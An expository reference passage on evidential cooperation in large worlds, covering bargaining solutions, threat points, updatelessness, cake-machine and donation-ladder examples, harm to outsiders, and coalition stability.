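Finnveden makes unlike situations comparable by treating "decide by this procedure" as the act that the agents have in common. An agent who follows the procedure looks for a joint policy, which lists what every participant should do. She must expect it to advance her values more than pursuing them herself would, given how much more likely the others are to follow the procedure if she does. Every other participant must expect the same for their own values, based on their own beliefs about their influence. The policy should also leave no gains unused, divide them fairly and be easy for agents to arrive at separately. If it isn't an obvious choice, it should at least work when other agents' approximations lead them to somewhat different policies.

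The procedure doesn't refer to anyone's particular situation, and an agent following it departs from her own goals only when she expects to benefit. Finnveden therefore thinks that one agent's decision to follow it is plausibly good evidence that others will too, even if following it means that one pays $1 and another sends $2.33. Chi and Aldred's general commitment rests on similar reasoning, but this procedure also includes a test for how much help to give.

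He admits that the procedure has serious gaps. No one can carry it out exactly, because it requires agents to estimate what strangers believe about their influence, and what those strangers believe about the beliefs of others. He doesn't know which approximations are good enough, or whether a human's honest approximation is evidence about far more capable agents who run a better version. Those more capable agents might also change the procedure considerably on reflection. It clearly goes wrong in one case he gives, where two agents do better by leaving out a third. The procedure also requires a fair division without defining one, so it needs a theory of how agents who want different things should settle on terms.

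### Bargaining without bargainers

Treutlein takes such a theory from economics. He models ECL as a bargaining problem, which consists of the results the agents could achieve together and a disagreement point, the result if they don't agree. The agents in ECL don't actually bargain, but they still have to arrive at some compromise, and many of them may independently find a simple rule based on plausible principles. Economists call such an answer a Schelling point.

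The best-known candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. Treutlein applies it to an example in which Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's utility equals the total the two spend on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns in each region, where spending z units on it gives him √(2z). If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, which raises her utility to about 11.3 and his to about 3.84. Both are then maximising the same weighted sum, in which a unit of Bob's utility counts about 1.92 times as much as a unit of Alice's. The bargain determines these weights, so nobody has to choose them beforehand.

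In the deal where Bob pays Alice, he sends $2.25 under the Nash solution, which gives Alice an expected gain of 12.5 cents and Bob 25 cents. Finnveden's answer differs because it equalises their gains, which reduces the total, since each extra dollar costs Bob a dollar but adds only 50 cents to Alice's expected gain. The Nash solution also gives the same answer whatever units the agents use, which is an advantage for paperclip and staple maximisers because they have no common unit in which their gains could be equal.

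Treutlein also considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have gained. It too would have Bob send $2.25, but Treutlein finds it less suitable for ECL. Suppose three agents divide a surplus, and two of them have the same values. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives those shared values half the surplus, as if only one agent held them, while the Nash solution gives those values two thirds. He also thinks that distant agents are more likely to discover the Nash solution, since it is simpler and has wider theoretical support.

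Agents in a large universe don't know whom they are dealing with, so Treutlein adds incomplete information. Each player has a type, which describes her values and what she can do, and she forms beliefs about other players' types after learning her own. If there are n players, n is very large and utilities add up across regions, the expected utility of a player of type t is approximately

(n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t).

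Here p(t′ | t) is the probability she assigns to another player being of type t′, and u(t′, t) is what a player of type t′ provides for type t. The sum runs over all types, including her own. As in Finnveden's model of large groups, a compromise benefits her if the help she expects from other types outweighs what players of her own type give up. In the model, doubting that another type will cooperate has the same effect as believing that type is rarer.

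To see how much such doubts matter, Treutlein considers two equally common types with equal resources, each of which underestimates how common the other is. The table applies his formulas to two kinds of diminishing returns. Gains are percentages of what each type would expect without the compromise.

| Probability that another player is of the other type | Gain if utility is the square root of resources | Gain if utility is the logarithm of resources (a billion units each) |
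|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

If value grows with the square root of resources, lowering the probability from 50% to 25% removes most of the gain, because each side expects less help and the terms both can accept also involve less exchange. Armstrong had earlier found this "double decrease" in a model of acausal trade. The gains shrink more slowly with logarithmic returns, which diminish so much faster that even a small share of a vast stock of resources is worth a lot.

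To examine whether rational agents could believe that the others will stick to such a compromise, Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the players share beliefs about how their choices are correlated, and each chooses an act whose expected result, given that she chooses it, is at least as good as any other act's. Treutlein extends one of Spohn's theorems to show that any plan that leaves every type at least as well off as pursuing its own values can be such an equilibrium. In the proof, each player treats her own departure from the plan as a sign that the others have gone back to pursuing their own values, so departing never looks better than complying.

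The Nash solution meets this condition when players who reach no agreement would simply pursue their own values. But so do many other outcomes. If Alice and Bob's decisions were perfectly linked, any payment between $1 and $5 would qualify. The theorem shows that some consistent set of beliefs would support cooperation, not that real agents hold those beliefs. The model also assumes that everyone starts from the same probabilities for the possible types, and Treutlein is unsure how much of ECL survives without this assumption. (How much the agents know when they settle the terms can matter as well.)

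### Threats and the baseline

So far the disagreement point has been what happens if everyone pursues their own values. John Nash also described another, the threat point, where each side plans what it would do without an agreement in order to improve its bargaining position. Treutlein gives an example in which one player, the bully, can harm the other, the target, by giving up a little of his own payoff. Each cell shows the target's payoff first and the bully's second.

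| | Bully cooperates | Bully defects | Bully attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Target defects | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without an agreement or any threats, both sides defect and get 3. The Nash solution gives each side 4 if that outcome is the baseline. But the bully could make an attack that lowers its own payoff by only 1 and the target's by 6, so the threat point is 2 for the bully and −3 for the target. With the threat point as the baseline, the Nash solution gives the bully 4.75 and the target 2.5. The target gets 5.5 more than she would if attacked, but 0.5 less than if both had ignored each other. Her only gain is avoiding an attack that the bully had no reason to make except as a threat.

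Treutlein proves that this result can also be a dependency equilibrium. The agents need only share a belief that refusing goes together with being attacked, so the formal theory alone doesn't rule out extortion. He still doubts that threats should count in ECL. Threats require an ability to commit to acts that one would otherwise avoid, distant agents make no explicit threats, and it seems reasonable for rational agents not to give in to coercion. But he regards the right disagreement point as an open question, partly because even the peaceful one is problematic when some agents can do better by forming a smaller group.

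Oesterheld's objection to self-serving scales gives another reason not to measure gains from the threat point. An agent who does so because she is good at doing harm has a reason that her targets don't share, so her choice is poor evidence that they will accept her terms. It is better evidence that other agents who can do harm will make the same choice, and some of them may be able to harm her.

When an opponent says she will destroy something, it can be hard to tell whether she is making a threat, because an agent who dislikes another's good may want to destroy it anyway. Suppose each of two agents can either make 1 unit of her own good or destroy 2 units of the other's good in her region. Each agent loses θ for every unit of the other's good that exists, so destroying 2 units is worth 2θ to her. At θ = 0.7, destruction is worth 1.4, so both will destroy if each follows her own values. An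 agreement to make their own goods instead leaves each 0.9 better off. At θ = 0.3, destruction is worth only 0.6, so both would make their own goods without any agreement. The same agreement then gains them nothing, although it appears to give each of them 2.1 if they measure from mutual destruction. An agent therefore needs to know what her opponent would do if there were nobody to bargain with before she can tell whether a compromise is worth having.

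## Can a cooperator regret it after learning more?

A compromise that an agent has good reason to accept can still leave her worse off. It harms her in expectation if, given what she knows when she accepts it, she should expect to do better without it. It harms her in fact if she ends up worse off than she would have been without it. People who insure a house risk the second kind of harm, since most houses never burn down, but they pay the premium before they know whether there will be a fire. An agent who compromises with strangers may have to make her sacrifice after learning that she will get nothing for it, and the strangers can't force her to make it.

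### The cake machine

Oesterheld gives an example in which two agents will soon share control of a distant machine that makes only one flavour of cake. On the first day they don't know which flavour. On the second day they find out, and each agent may press one of two buttons. One button sends 1 unit of cake to herself, and the other sends 1.2 units to the other agent. Agent 1 values a unit of strawberry cake at 2 and a unit of vanilla at 1, while agent 2 values strawberry at 1 and vanilla at 2. They can't communicate, but they reason alike about compromise and can settle on terms on the first day.

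Suppose that both flavours are equally likely. The table shows what agent 1 gets. Agent 2 gets the same amounts with the flavours swapped.

| What the agents do | If it makes strawberry | If it makes vanilla | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to herself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Both send cake to whoever prefers the flavour | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

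(The equal odds and the expected values are this reference's own arithmetic, as are the calculations with θ below.)

Both agents expect to do best if all the cake goes to whoever prefers it. They would choose this policy if they maximised the plain sum of their utilities, which Oesterheld thinks is reasonable on the first day because their situations are symmetrical. Then the machine turns out to make vanilla. Agent 2 gets 2.2 units, worth 4.4 to her, and agent 1 gets nothing, although she would have had 1 without any compromise.

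Agent 1 would now like different terms. Oesterheld notes that on the second day, counting her utility double might seem more natural, so that a unit of vanilla has the same weight whoever eats it. Each agent would then send cake to the other, because 1.2 units are more than 1, and both would do better than without a compromise. But if they always set the terms after learning the flavour, they will end up with the policy in the second row, worth 1.8 to each instead of 2.2. On the first day, each therefore wants the original terms to bind them both, even though she may be the one who loses.

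Opposed values make these terms less attractive and harder to keep. If each agent loses θ for every unit of value the other gets, the expected gain over having no compromise falls from 0.7 to 0.7(1 − θ), and the unlucky agent's loss from complying rises from 1 to 1 + 2.4θ. At θ = 0.5, each agent expects to gain only 0.35, and loses 2.2 by complying if the machine makes the wrong flavour.

The more opposed two agents are, the more uncertain they must also be about the flavour for both to agree. At θ = 0, both prefer these terms to no compromise if the chance of strawberry is between about 29% and 71%. At θ = 0.5, the chance must be between about 43% and 57%, and at θ = 1 no odds are good for both. A slight hint about the flavour on the first day could therefore stop two opponents from agreeing.

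### Should the loser still pay?

An updateless agent follows the policy she would have committed to before she received her current information. If agent 1 is updateless, she sends her cake to agent 2. Updateless agents still use what they learn. As Oesterheld points out, they throw away an apple that tastes foul, because that is what they would have planned to do with a foul apple. Their behaviour is unusual only when a policy is beneficial in circumstances that they now know are not their own.

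The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A very reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. When the coin lands tails, an updateless agent pays.

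Many people find this absurd, since she knows she has lost and can gain nothing by paying. Oesterheld, who favours updatelessness, grants that keeping the $100 is the "winning" move once the coin has landed. Agent 1 can make the same argument about the cake. Sending it away leaves her worse off by 1 and isn't even evidence of anything good for her. She agreed to compromise for the sake of her own values, but the compromise now benefits only agent 2's. She may admit that yesterday she would have wanted to bind herself, but point out that she didn't.

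The reply is that agents who reason this way could never have got 4.4. The two agents think alike, so if agent 1 keeps her cake whenever the machine makes vanilla, agent 2 will keep hers whenever it makes strawberry. Keeping the cake is therefore part of a policy worth at most 1.8. Critics can accept this and still say it is a reason to become, before the flavour is known, someone who gives up her cake. It doesn't follow that agent 1 should give hers up today if she has not become such a person, and this looks like the critics' strongest point.

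People disagree about whether it matters that she never made a commitment. Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit her future self to a decision unless that self will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. She might put money in escrow, make a public promise, rewrite her own motives, or just try to be consistent. Some agents in his examples were created after the experiment began, so they had no earlier self who could commit them. He argues that they should decide as the others do, because a problem's history is irrelevant if the choices, probabilities and consequences are the same. To support this, he imagines an agent who has forgotten her past and can pay to have her memories back while she decides. It seems that she shouldn't pay, because the memories wouldn't help her. But Armstrong's agents still don't know how the coin landed when they choose, so a critic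 could accept his principle and conclude that agent 1 should keep her cake whether or not she has a past.

The dispute matters less if there are many cake machines. Suppose that agent 1 cares how much cake strawberry lovers get anywhere in the universe, and that some distant machines make strawberry. Then somewhere a vanilla lover has to decide whether to give up strawberry cake for someone who likes it more. If agent 1 complies, she loses 1. If the distant vanilla lover also complies, a strawberry lover gains 2.4. With two such agents, agent 1 only needs an influence above 0.42, and she needn't be updateless. At θ = 0.5, she needs an influence above 0.76. These are the earlier thresholds for making each other's goods, with m = 2.4.

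An agent who finds that her own region suits other people's goals better has therefore not necessarily lost. Oesterheld similarly says that terms that lower an agent's utility in her own universe may work differently in others. She faces something like counterfactual mugging only if she learns that the terms are bad for her overall, for example because nearly all the machines make vanilla. Oesterheld doubts that agents will often learn this. They would need broad and reliable knowledge of the decisions that cooperators face elsewhere and of how those decisions affect each set of values.

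### Knowing what the others will do

Learning about the other agents' choices can remove the reason to cooperate, even when the terms are fair. In a variant of the donation game that Oesterheld calls the devious postal worker, a player takes a postcard marked C, for "cooperate", to the post office. The postal worker, who almost always predicts these games correctly, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect and one will cooperate. He then hands back the card in case she wants to change it.

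If she trusts him, she gets $2 by cooperating and $7 by defecting. She should also defect if he says that all 19 will cooperate, since she would still get $5 more. In both cases her influence on the others is about zero, because she has already learned from his forecast what they will do.

Afterwards she realises that he told everyone the same kind of thing. Hearing the forecast gave each player a good reason to defect, so the forecast came true. The information was useful to each player individually but made them worse off as a group. Oesterheld's phrase for this is "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

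His remedy is for the players to commit, before they reach the counter, to cooperating whatever forecast they hear. A forecast of defection can then no longer cause the defections it predicts. As Oesterheld says, this works only if the others' decisions are linked to hers. If a reliable forecast still predicts 18 defectors, at most one other player can have made the same commitment. Keeping hers then loses her $5, and the other player's cooperation gains her only $2. She could protect herself by committing to cooperate only if the forecast shows at least three other cooperators, who would be worth $6 to her. But if everyone adopts that condition, a forecast of universal defection will come true again. An unconditional commitment is therefore better than a conditional one when all the players make it, but worse among strangers who may not.

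No one can tell an agent what distant agents have chosen, but if she knew enough about how minds develop, she might be able to predict what most of them will choose. The better her predictions, the less her own decision tells her about theirs, and the more her cooperation depends on being updateless, meaning that she follows the policy she would have chosen before she learned what she now knows. Whether she should cooperate if she expects the others to do so anyway is a separate question.

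### Knowing one's place

An agent can also lose her reason to cooperate by learning about her own position. In Oesterheld's donation ladder, players are on a long list, and nobody knows her own position. Sending C gives $5 to the next player on the list, while sending D gives the sender $2. If there are 100 players who all reason alike, each has a 99% chance of having someone above her, so she gets $4.95 on average if everyone cooperates and $2 if everyone defects.

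Now suppose that they know their positions. No. 1 has nobody above her, so she can't gain from anyone's cooperation and defects. No. 2 can work out that she will get nothing from No. 1 whatever she does, so she defects too. No. 3 can predict that and also defects, and so on down to No. 100. No. 42 has almost the same choice as No. 41, and their decisions would be closely linked if they looked only at their own situations. No. 42 defects only because she has thought about the 41 players above her.

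Oesterheld suggests that players well down the list might do better not to think about the top of it, and to assume instead that people with similar numbers will choose as they do. This advice is fragile, because a player who understands why she should avoid the argument has probably already followed it. Updateless players don't need to avoid it. They all cooperate, including No. 1, who gives up $2 and gets nothing. If No. 1 refuses but the rest are updateless, only No. 2 loses by it, because No. 2 still pays No. 3.

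Differences in power can produce the same structure, since strong agents can often help weak ones who cannot help them in return. Oesterheld imagines a galaxy of civilisations that hide their strength, in which one discovers a primitive neighbour it could easily destroy for its resources. It has a reason to spare the neighbour if its decision is linked to those of other civilisations, because some of them may be stronger than it is. If all civilisations revealed their strength, the strongest would know it had nothing to fear from the rest and would spare its neighbours only if it was updateless or had committed to this earlier.

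### Agents who already know the bad news

Agent 1 and the player at the top of the ladder would both have agreed to cooperate before they learned their situations. But some agents may have known for as long as they have thought about cooperation that their values are rare, that they have little power, or that most others dislike what they want.

Having rare values is not alone a reason to refuse to cooperate. In Treutlein's example, three quarters of agents are of one type and one quarter are of another, and everyone knows this. Each agent can divide her efforts between the two types' goals, with diminishing returns. If they all pursue their own goals, the common type gets 0.75 and the rare type 0.25. Under the Nash bargaining solution, with each type weighted by how common it is, they get about 0.92 and 0.39. The rare type's payoff rises by more than half, and the common type's by less than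 a quarter. Treutlein measures these gains after the agents know their own values, so they don't have to be updateless about being in the minority to benefit.

Treutlein assumes that the two types are indifferent to each other's goals. If their goals are opposed, the same terms harm the rare type once θ is above about 0.8, because the common type gains more than the rare type. Terms that gave each type an extra 0.16 would still benefit both at any θ below 1. But he also assumes that the agents can commit to the terms and won't change them when they learn more about their circumstances. He considers this plausible if they can bind themselves, or if they never learn enough for it to matter.

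Weak agents, like players near the bottom of the ladder, have little to give up and much to gain from stronger agents. They should therefore worry more about what strong agents may learn than about what they may learn themselves. A strong agent who knows that nobody stronger exists has no reason to be generous unless she is updateless. A weak agent's willingness to cooperate is also poor evidence of what she will do, because the weak agent cooperates in the hope of receiving help, which the strong agent cannot expect.

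Agents whose values are widely disliked have the most to lose. Suppose one of twenty agents makes a good that is worth 1 to her but that each of the other nineteen counts as a loss of 0.1. They consider a policy of giving up any good that harms others more in total than it benefits its maker. The others lose 1.9 from her good, so she would have to give it up. Someone who didn't know which of the twenty she was would expect to gain 0.045 from this policy. But the agent who makes this good loses 1, and if nobody else makes anything that others dislike, she gets nothing in return.

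Whether an updateless agent should accept such a policy depends on how much of her knowledge she is supposed to set aside. Oesterheld thinks updatelessness makes somewhat more appealing the argument that people who didn't know who they would be would choose equal weights. But the cake agents already knew their own tastes on the first day and lacked only the flavour. The maker of the disliked good always had her values, so the policy was never in her interest. She can also point out that commitments in Armstrong's theory don't bind a later self with different preferences, and that an imaginary predecessor without her values would have had different preferences. Oesterheld's main argument for updatelessness is that agents would commit to it before receiving new information, and he describes the justifications that don't rely on this as less well established. The commitment argument gives her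 a reason to be updateless about what she has yet to learn, but not to honour a bargain that was bad for her when she first considered it.

Her situation is different if the others' goods are as unpopular as hers. Suppose each of the twenty makes 1 unit of a good that all the others count as a loss of 0.1. Each then gets 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, and all of them would be better off if they all stopped. An agent who stops loses 1 and can expect to save 1.9p, where p is her influence on each of the others, so stopping is worthwhile if p is above about 0.53. She can know what she wants and still have reason to stop, but only if she has a fairly strong link to agents who want something else. If DiGiovanni is right that agents are linked much more closely to those who share their values, she may not have one.

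Oesterheld recommends persuading superrational agents to become updateless before they learn information that would change the terms they want. There may be plenty of time to do this before they learn facts about distant regions. But people can often tell, without knowing anything about the rest of the universe, that others object to what they want, and they may have known this long before they heard of updatelessness.

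## Can cooperation between others harm an outsider?

An agent with widely disliked values can refuse to join a compromise, but she can't stop other agents from cooperating with each other. She is then an outsider, who takes no part in their cooperation but may gain or lose from it. To find out which, we can hold her own behaviour fixed and compare what she gets if they cooperate with what she gets if they each pursue their own values. (Whether she would do better to join them is a separate question.)

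In the example where two agents can each make either 1 unit of their own good or m units of the other's, cooperation raises the amount of each good from 1 to m. If an outsider values each unit of one good at a and each unit of the other at b, with negative values for goods she dislikes, their cooperation changes her payoff by (m − 1)(a + b). With m = 3, an outsider for whom a is 0.5 and b is −0.7 loses 0.4, even though she likes one of the goods. (This formula, like the other examples here without a named source, is original to this reference.)

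The outsider's loss doesn't depend on how much the cooperators dislike each other's goods, but their own gains depend on it heavily. Suppose she loses 0.3 for every unit of either good. With m = 3, she loses 1.2 from their cooperation at any θ. The cooperators gain 2 each at θ = 0, but only 0.2 each at θ = 0.9. If utilities can be compared at all, a deal between near enemies is more likely than a deal between strangers to harm outsiders more than it benefits the cooperators.

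### Outsiders who lose

Cooperation harms outsiders most clearly when the cooperators want something that everybody else detests. Oesterheld imagines a donation game for twenty sadists who enjoy nothing except torturing people. The organiser pays them in hours with a slave instead of dollars. With the original game's numbers, a sadist who sends D gets 5 hours for herself, while one who sends C gives 2 hours to each of the other nineteen. If they all cooperate, each gets 38 hours, for a total of 760 hours of torture, compared with 100 if they all defect.

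As in the original game, each sadist should cooperate if her influence on the others is above about 0.13. Anyone who cares about the slaves must hope that her influence is lower. Oesterheld says that the moral choice is to defect, but a decision theory doesn't determine anyone's goals. One could combine the right decision theory with the right moral views and call the result a theory of rational choice, but a pure sadist who adopted it would serve her own goals badly. Oesterheld adds that most real sadists want other things too. Many know that their urges are wrong, and good reasoning may lead them to seek professional help.

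The usual terms of superrational cooperation don't protect the slaves either. Oesterheld argues that cooperators can safely leave out everyone who doesn't cooperate superrationally, because no cooperator has to fear that this rule will exclude her. The rule excludes young children, animals, committed causal decision theorists, and any slave who has never thought about superrational cooperation. He acknowledges that ordinary morality differs greatly on this point, and says he cares about all of them himself.

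The slaves' welfare still counts if enough of the cooperators care about it. An hour of torture is worth 1 to the one sadist who benefits. Suppose the sadists formed a compromise with eleven people who each count that hour as a loss of 0.1, and everyone's utility had equal weight. The eleven would lose 1.1 in total, more than the sadist gains, so the group would rule out the torture. What happens to the slaves therefore depends on who belongs to the group, and the sadists have a motive to keep the eleven out.

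Cooperation between former rivals can also hurt an outsider who benefited from their rivalry. When Rebecca and Christopher stop funding opposite sides of the gun debate, the $2,000 they had been spending to roughly no effect goes to Oxfam instead. That is a worse outcome for someone who thinks Oxfam does more harm than good.

The same can happen between distant agents who dislike each other's goods. At θ = 0.7, the two opponents described earlier each destroy 2 units of the other's good unless they agree to make 1 unit of their own instead. That agreement benefits them both, but it leaves 6 more units of the two goods, because the agents spare 4 units and make 2 new ones. An outsider who loses 0.5 for every unit of either good loses 3 from the agreement.

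An outsider can lose even if she likes everything the cooperators make, because they may stop making something she likes more. Treutlein describes a three-player case in which players 1 and 2 can pursue their own goals, pursue a goal they share, or take a third option. One can picture that player 1 loves orchards, player 2 loves meadows, and both also like fountains. Player 3 cares only about bees.

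| What players 1 and 2 do | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pursues her own goal | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Both pursue the goal they share | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Both take the third option | 6 | 6 | 17 |

Player 3 can make 5 units for herself whatever the others do. If the others plant orchards and meadows, she gets another 10 as a by-product, though neither of them planted anything for the bees. If they cooperate and build fountains instead, her total falls from 15 units to 5, even though she doesn't object to fountains and nobody has acted against her.

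Agents with unusual values may be especially exposed to this kind of loss. Oesterheld thinks that superrational cooperators should usually avoid competing to change what their societies care about, since those who want less concern for suffering will try as hard as those who want more. But he makes an exception for a society whose values are far from the cooperators' average, because they may all benefit from moving its values closer to that average. Suppose that one of a hundred equally wealthy societies spends all its wealth on eternal flames and the others spend nothing on them. If cooperators persuade every society to spend 0.1% on flames, total spending on flames falls by 90%, which leaves an outsider who values flames worse off.

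### Outsiders who gain

If we reverse the outsider's tastes, some of these losses become gains. An outsider who places a value of 0.5 on each unit of the two goods that the opponents were destroying gains 3 when they stop. She gives up nothing, and she would gain just as much if the opponents didn't know she existed.

An outsider can even gain more than the cooperators. Suppose the two agents each make 1 unit of a shared good, worth 0.4 to everyone, instead of 1 unit of their own good. At θ = 0.5, each gains 0.3. An outsider who is indifferent to the goods they gave up gains 0.8, because she benefits from both units of the shared good and gives up nothing. Similarly, if a million galaxy owners replace simulations of themselves with flourishing civilisations, anyone who values such civilisations gains a million galaxies of them, even if she owns no galaxy.

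How often this happens depends on how widely people share the values that cooperators serve. Oesterheld expects visions of a good future to differ a lot. Some people want concentrated pleasure everywhere, and others want human societies of a particular political kind. But he thinks almost all value systems count premature death, suffering, war and extinction as bad. If he is right, cooperators who know little about each other's values have a reason to begin by preventing these things, and most outsiders would benefit.

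He also argues that superrational cooperators have a reason to encourage cooperation between people who have never heard of superrationality. Suppose two neighbours are in a prisoner's dilemma where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A superrational third person has no stake in the outcome, but she knows that the two neighbours' values are equally common among distant cooperators. She acts on those cooperators' behalf, so she gives the neighbours' payoffs equal weight. The total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so she should try to persuade both to cooperate. If she succeeds where both would have defected, each neighbour gains 1 from acausal cooperation in which neither took part.

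Oesterheld adds the condition that making peace must not hurt a third group of superrational agents. Even preventing a nuclear war could violate this condition. Survivors of a nuclear war might grow used to violence, rebuild civilisation and care less than we do about cruelty to animals, criminals or the weak. Distant agents who want societies to have such values would lose if the war never happened, and if there were enough of them, cooperators would have a reason to sabotage the peace. He doesn't find this plausible, which seems right, because it rests on a chain of doubtful guesses about how survivors would change. As he states it, though, the condition protects only outsiders who cooperate superrationally with someone.

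### Finnveden's three-player game

In the examples so far, the outsider had nothing to offer. Finnveden describes a game in which an outsider who could help still cannot join the bargain or get any compensation for her losses. This is also the case where his procedure for finding joint policies goes wrong.

Three players, i, j and k, each have a button. If i presses, i and k each lose $1 and j gets $3. If j presses, j and k each lose $1 and i gets $3. If k presses, k loses $1, and i and j get $1 each. The players can also send each other money without any loss.

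| What happens | i gets | j gets | k gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only i presses | −$1 | $3 | −$1 | $1 |
| i and j press | $2 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| All three press | $3 | $3 | −$3 | $3 |
| All three press, then i and j each send k $2 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $3 |

Pressing costs i $1 and brings i $3 if j presses too, so i should press if i's influence on j is above 1/3. The same holds for j. Each press also costs k $1, and neither i nor j bears any of that cost.

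If i and j cooperate without k, they get $2 each, so they won't accept less in a deal that includes k. And k won't willingly accept less than the $0 that k would get if nobody cooperated. A deal that satisfied all three would therefore need at least $2 + $2 + $0 = $4. But each press adds only $1 to the total, so the three can produce at most $3. Payments between players don't change that total, so they can't make up the missing dollar.

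The last row of the table shows how misleading the usual comparison can be. All three players are $1 better off there than if nobody had cooperated, which is a fair division. An agent who followed Finnveden's procedure exactly would expect an outcome like this, because the procedure compares taking part only with a world where everyone pursues their own values. But i can reason that if i cooperates with j and ignores k, j will probably do the same, and i needs only j's cooperation to get $2 instead of $1. Finnveden therefore thinks it more likely that i and j will leave k out. He makes an exception for games that are part of a larger setting where treating people fairly matters.

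Player k has too little to offer, because cooperation between i and j costs k $2 while k's button adds only $1 to the total. If the button gave i and j $2 each instead of $1, it would add $3. The three players would then produce $5 by all pressing their buttons, and they could divide this into $2.25 each for i and j and $0.50 for k. In general, a deal that satisfies everyone exists in this game only if k's participation adds at least as much as k loses when the other two cooperate. Agents who are weak, or bad at making what others want, will often add less than that.

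Distance makes the test harder to pass. Agents in different parts of the universe can't send each other money, so i and j could compensate k only by doing something in their own regions that k values. If each dollar they gave up did only 50 cents' worth of good by k's values, k's button would have to add even more to the total.

### Which groups hold together?

Game theorists call a group of players who act together a coalition. In the simplest theory, a coalition's worth is the most its members can obtain together, whatever outsiders do. That theory doesn't fit Finnveden's game, because what k can obtain alone depends on how the others group themselves. k gets $0 if i and j act separately, but −$2 if they form a coalition. A more general theory therefore gives a coalition a separate worth for each way the remaining players might divide into groups.

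A compromise is stable, or "in the core", if no coalition can break away and give all its members more. In a version of Finnveden's game where k can count on i and j to stop cooperating when k refuses, the core is empty, because k will insist on at least $0 and the others on $4 between them. If i and j will cooperate whatever k does, k's alternative is −$2 and the core contains many outcomes, in all of which k loses between $1 and $2. An agreement in the core can therefore be very bad for one of its members.

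Coalitions matter for evidential cooperation in large worlds because an agent need not cooperate with everyone whose decisions are linked to hers. If some of these agents would do better by cooperating only with each other, distant agents who can't communicate have to work out which smaller groups will form and on what terms. Treutlein analyses this problem, which he says CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* had discussed informally. For simplicity, he assumes the players know each other's values and options.

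He first shows that a coalition may break up a compromise based on the Nash bargaining solution, even when the players who leave do no harm to the one they leave behind. Three players can each make 3 units for themselves. Players 1 and 2 can instead pursue a compromise that gives them 5 each, or help player 3 while giving up little, but player 3 can do almost nothing for them. The Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67, even though all she does is make her own 3 units. Players 1 and 2 would do better to leave and take 5 each. Player 3 would then get 3, the same as if nobody had cooperated, whereas k and the lover of bees end up worse off than they would have been without cooperation.

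In the case with the bees, Treutlein assumes that a player who leaves the compromise can expect everyone else to go back to their own goals. Player 3 could then get 15 by leaving, and players 1 and 2 could get 8 each by leaving together. Players 1 and 2 get 8 each only if they both build fountains, which leaves player 3 with 5, so no outcome gives all three players at least this much and the core is empty. The third option, with payoffs of 6, 6 and 17, is better for everyone than no cooperation, but players 1 and 2 would abandon it for 8 each.

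The result is different if players who leave must be prepared for the rest to form whatever coalitions suit them, but the rest cannot choose actions just to punish those who left. Treutlein proves that the core is then never empty, provided that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each agent's actions. In the bee example, the core includes the outcome where players 1 and 2 get 8 each and player 3 gets 5. This compromise is stable, but player 3 is still 10 units worse off than if the other two had never cooperated.

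Some outsiders may well have utilities that don't add up in this way, a case Treutlein leaves open. Suppose 100 people have a happiness of 8 each, and cooperators add another 100 with a happiness of 4 each. Total happiness rises from 800 to 1,200, but average happiness falls from 8 to 6. An outsider who cares about the average is worse off by her own values, even if she wishes the new people well.

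Treutlein doubts that everyone pursuing their own goals is the right baseline for a compromise, because the core can be empty when measured against it. He suggests using the most that each player could be sure of getting if the others formed whatever coalitions suited them. In the bees example, this is 5 for each player, so player 3's fall from 15 to 5 no longer counts as a loss. He says that the new baseline guarantees stability, but it doesn't do so here if the players adopt the Nash solution. Measured from 5 each, that solution gives 7 each to players 1 and 2 and 11 to player 3, so players 1 and 2 would still leave to get 8 each.

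Oesterheld suggests that cooperators might hesitate to leave anyone out. As with Dennis's exemption, an agent who looks for membership rules that favour her should expect others to do the same, and some of their rules may exclude her. This reason is weak in Finnveden's game taken alone, because i needs only j, and j has no better partner. It is stronger if similar games are played throughout the universe and agents often find themselves in k's position. Someone equally likely to be i, j or k would expect about 67 cents if the pair always left k out, and $1 if all three always pressed their buttons. But an agent who knows that she will nearly always be i doesn't have this reason to include k. Oesterheld also wonders how far superrational agents would split into clusters whose decisions are closely linked, especially if the closest links are between agents who share the same values. Outsiders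 with opposed values would have more to fear from such a cluster, since its members would be less worried about being excluded themselves.

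## Should an agent join or abstain when others may cooperate anyway?

An agent who thinks that others may cooperate without her has to estimate both the probability p₁ that they cooperate if she joins and the probability p₀ that they cooperate if she abstains. The difference, p₁ − p₀, is her influence on them. She should join if the expected value of joining, given p₁, is higher than the expected value of abstaining, given p₀.

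If the others' cooperation is worth the same to her either way, only the difference between p₁ and p₀ matters, as in the donation game. Opposition changes what their cooperation is worth. Take the player who receives $2 whenever another player sends C but dislikes what the recipients do with the money, and let the size of that dislike vary. (The calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

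| Her loss each time anyone sends C | What another player's C is worth to her | What her own C costs her | She should send C if her influence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2 | $5 | 0.13 |
| $1 | $1 | $6 | 0.32 |
| $1.80 | $0.20 | $6.80 | no level is enough |
| $2.50 | −$0.50 | $7.50 | no level is enough |

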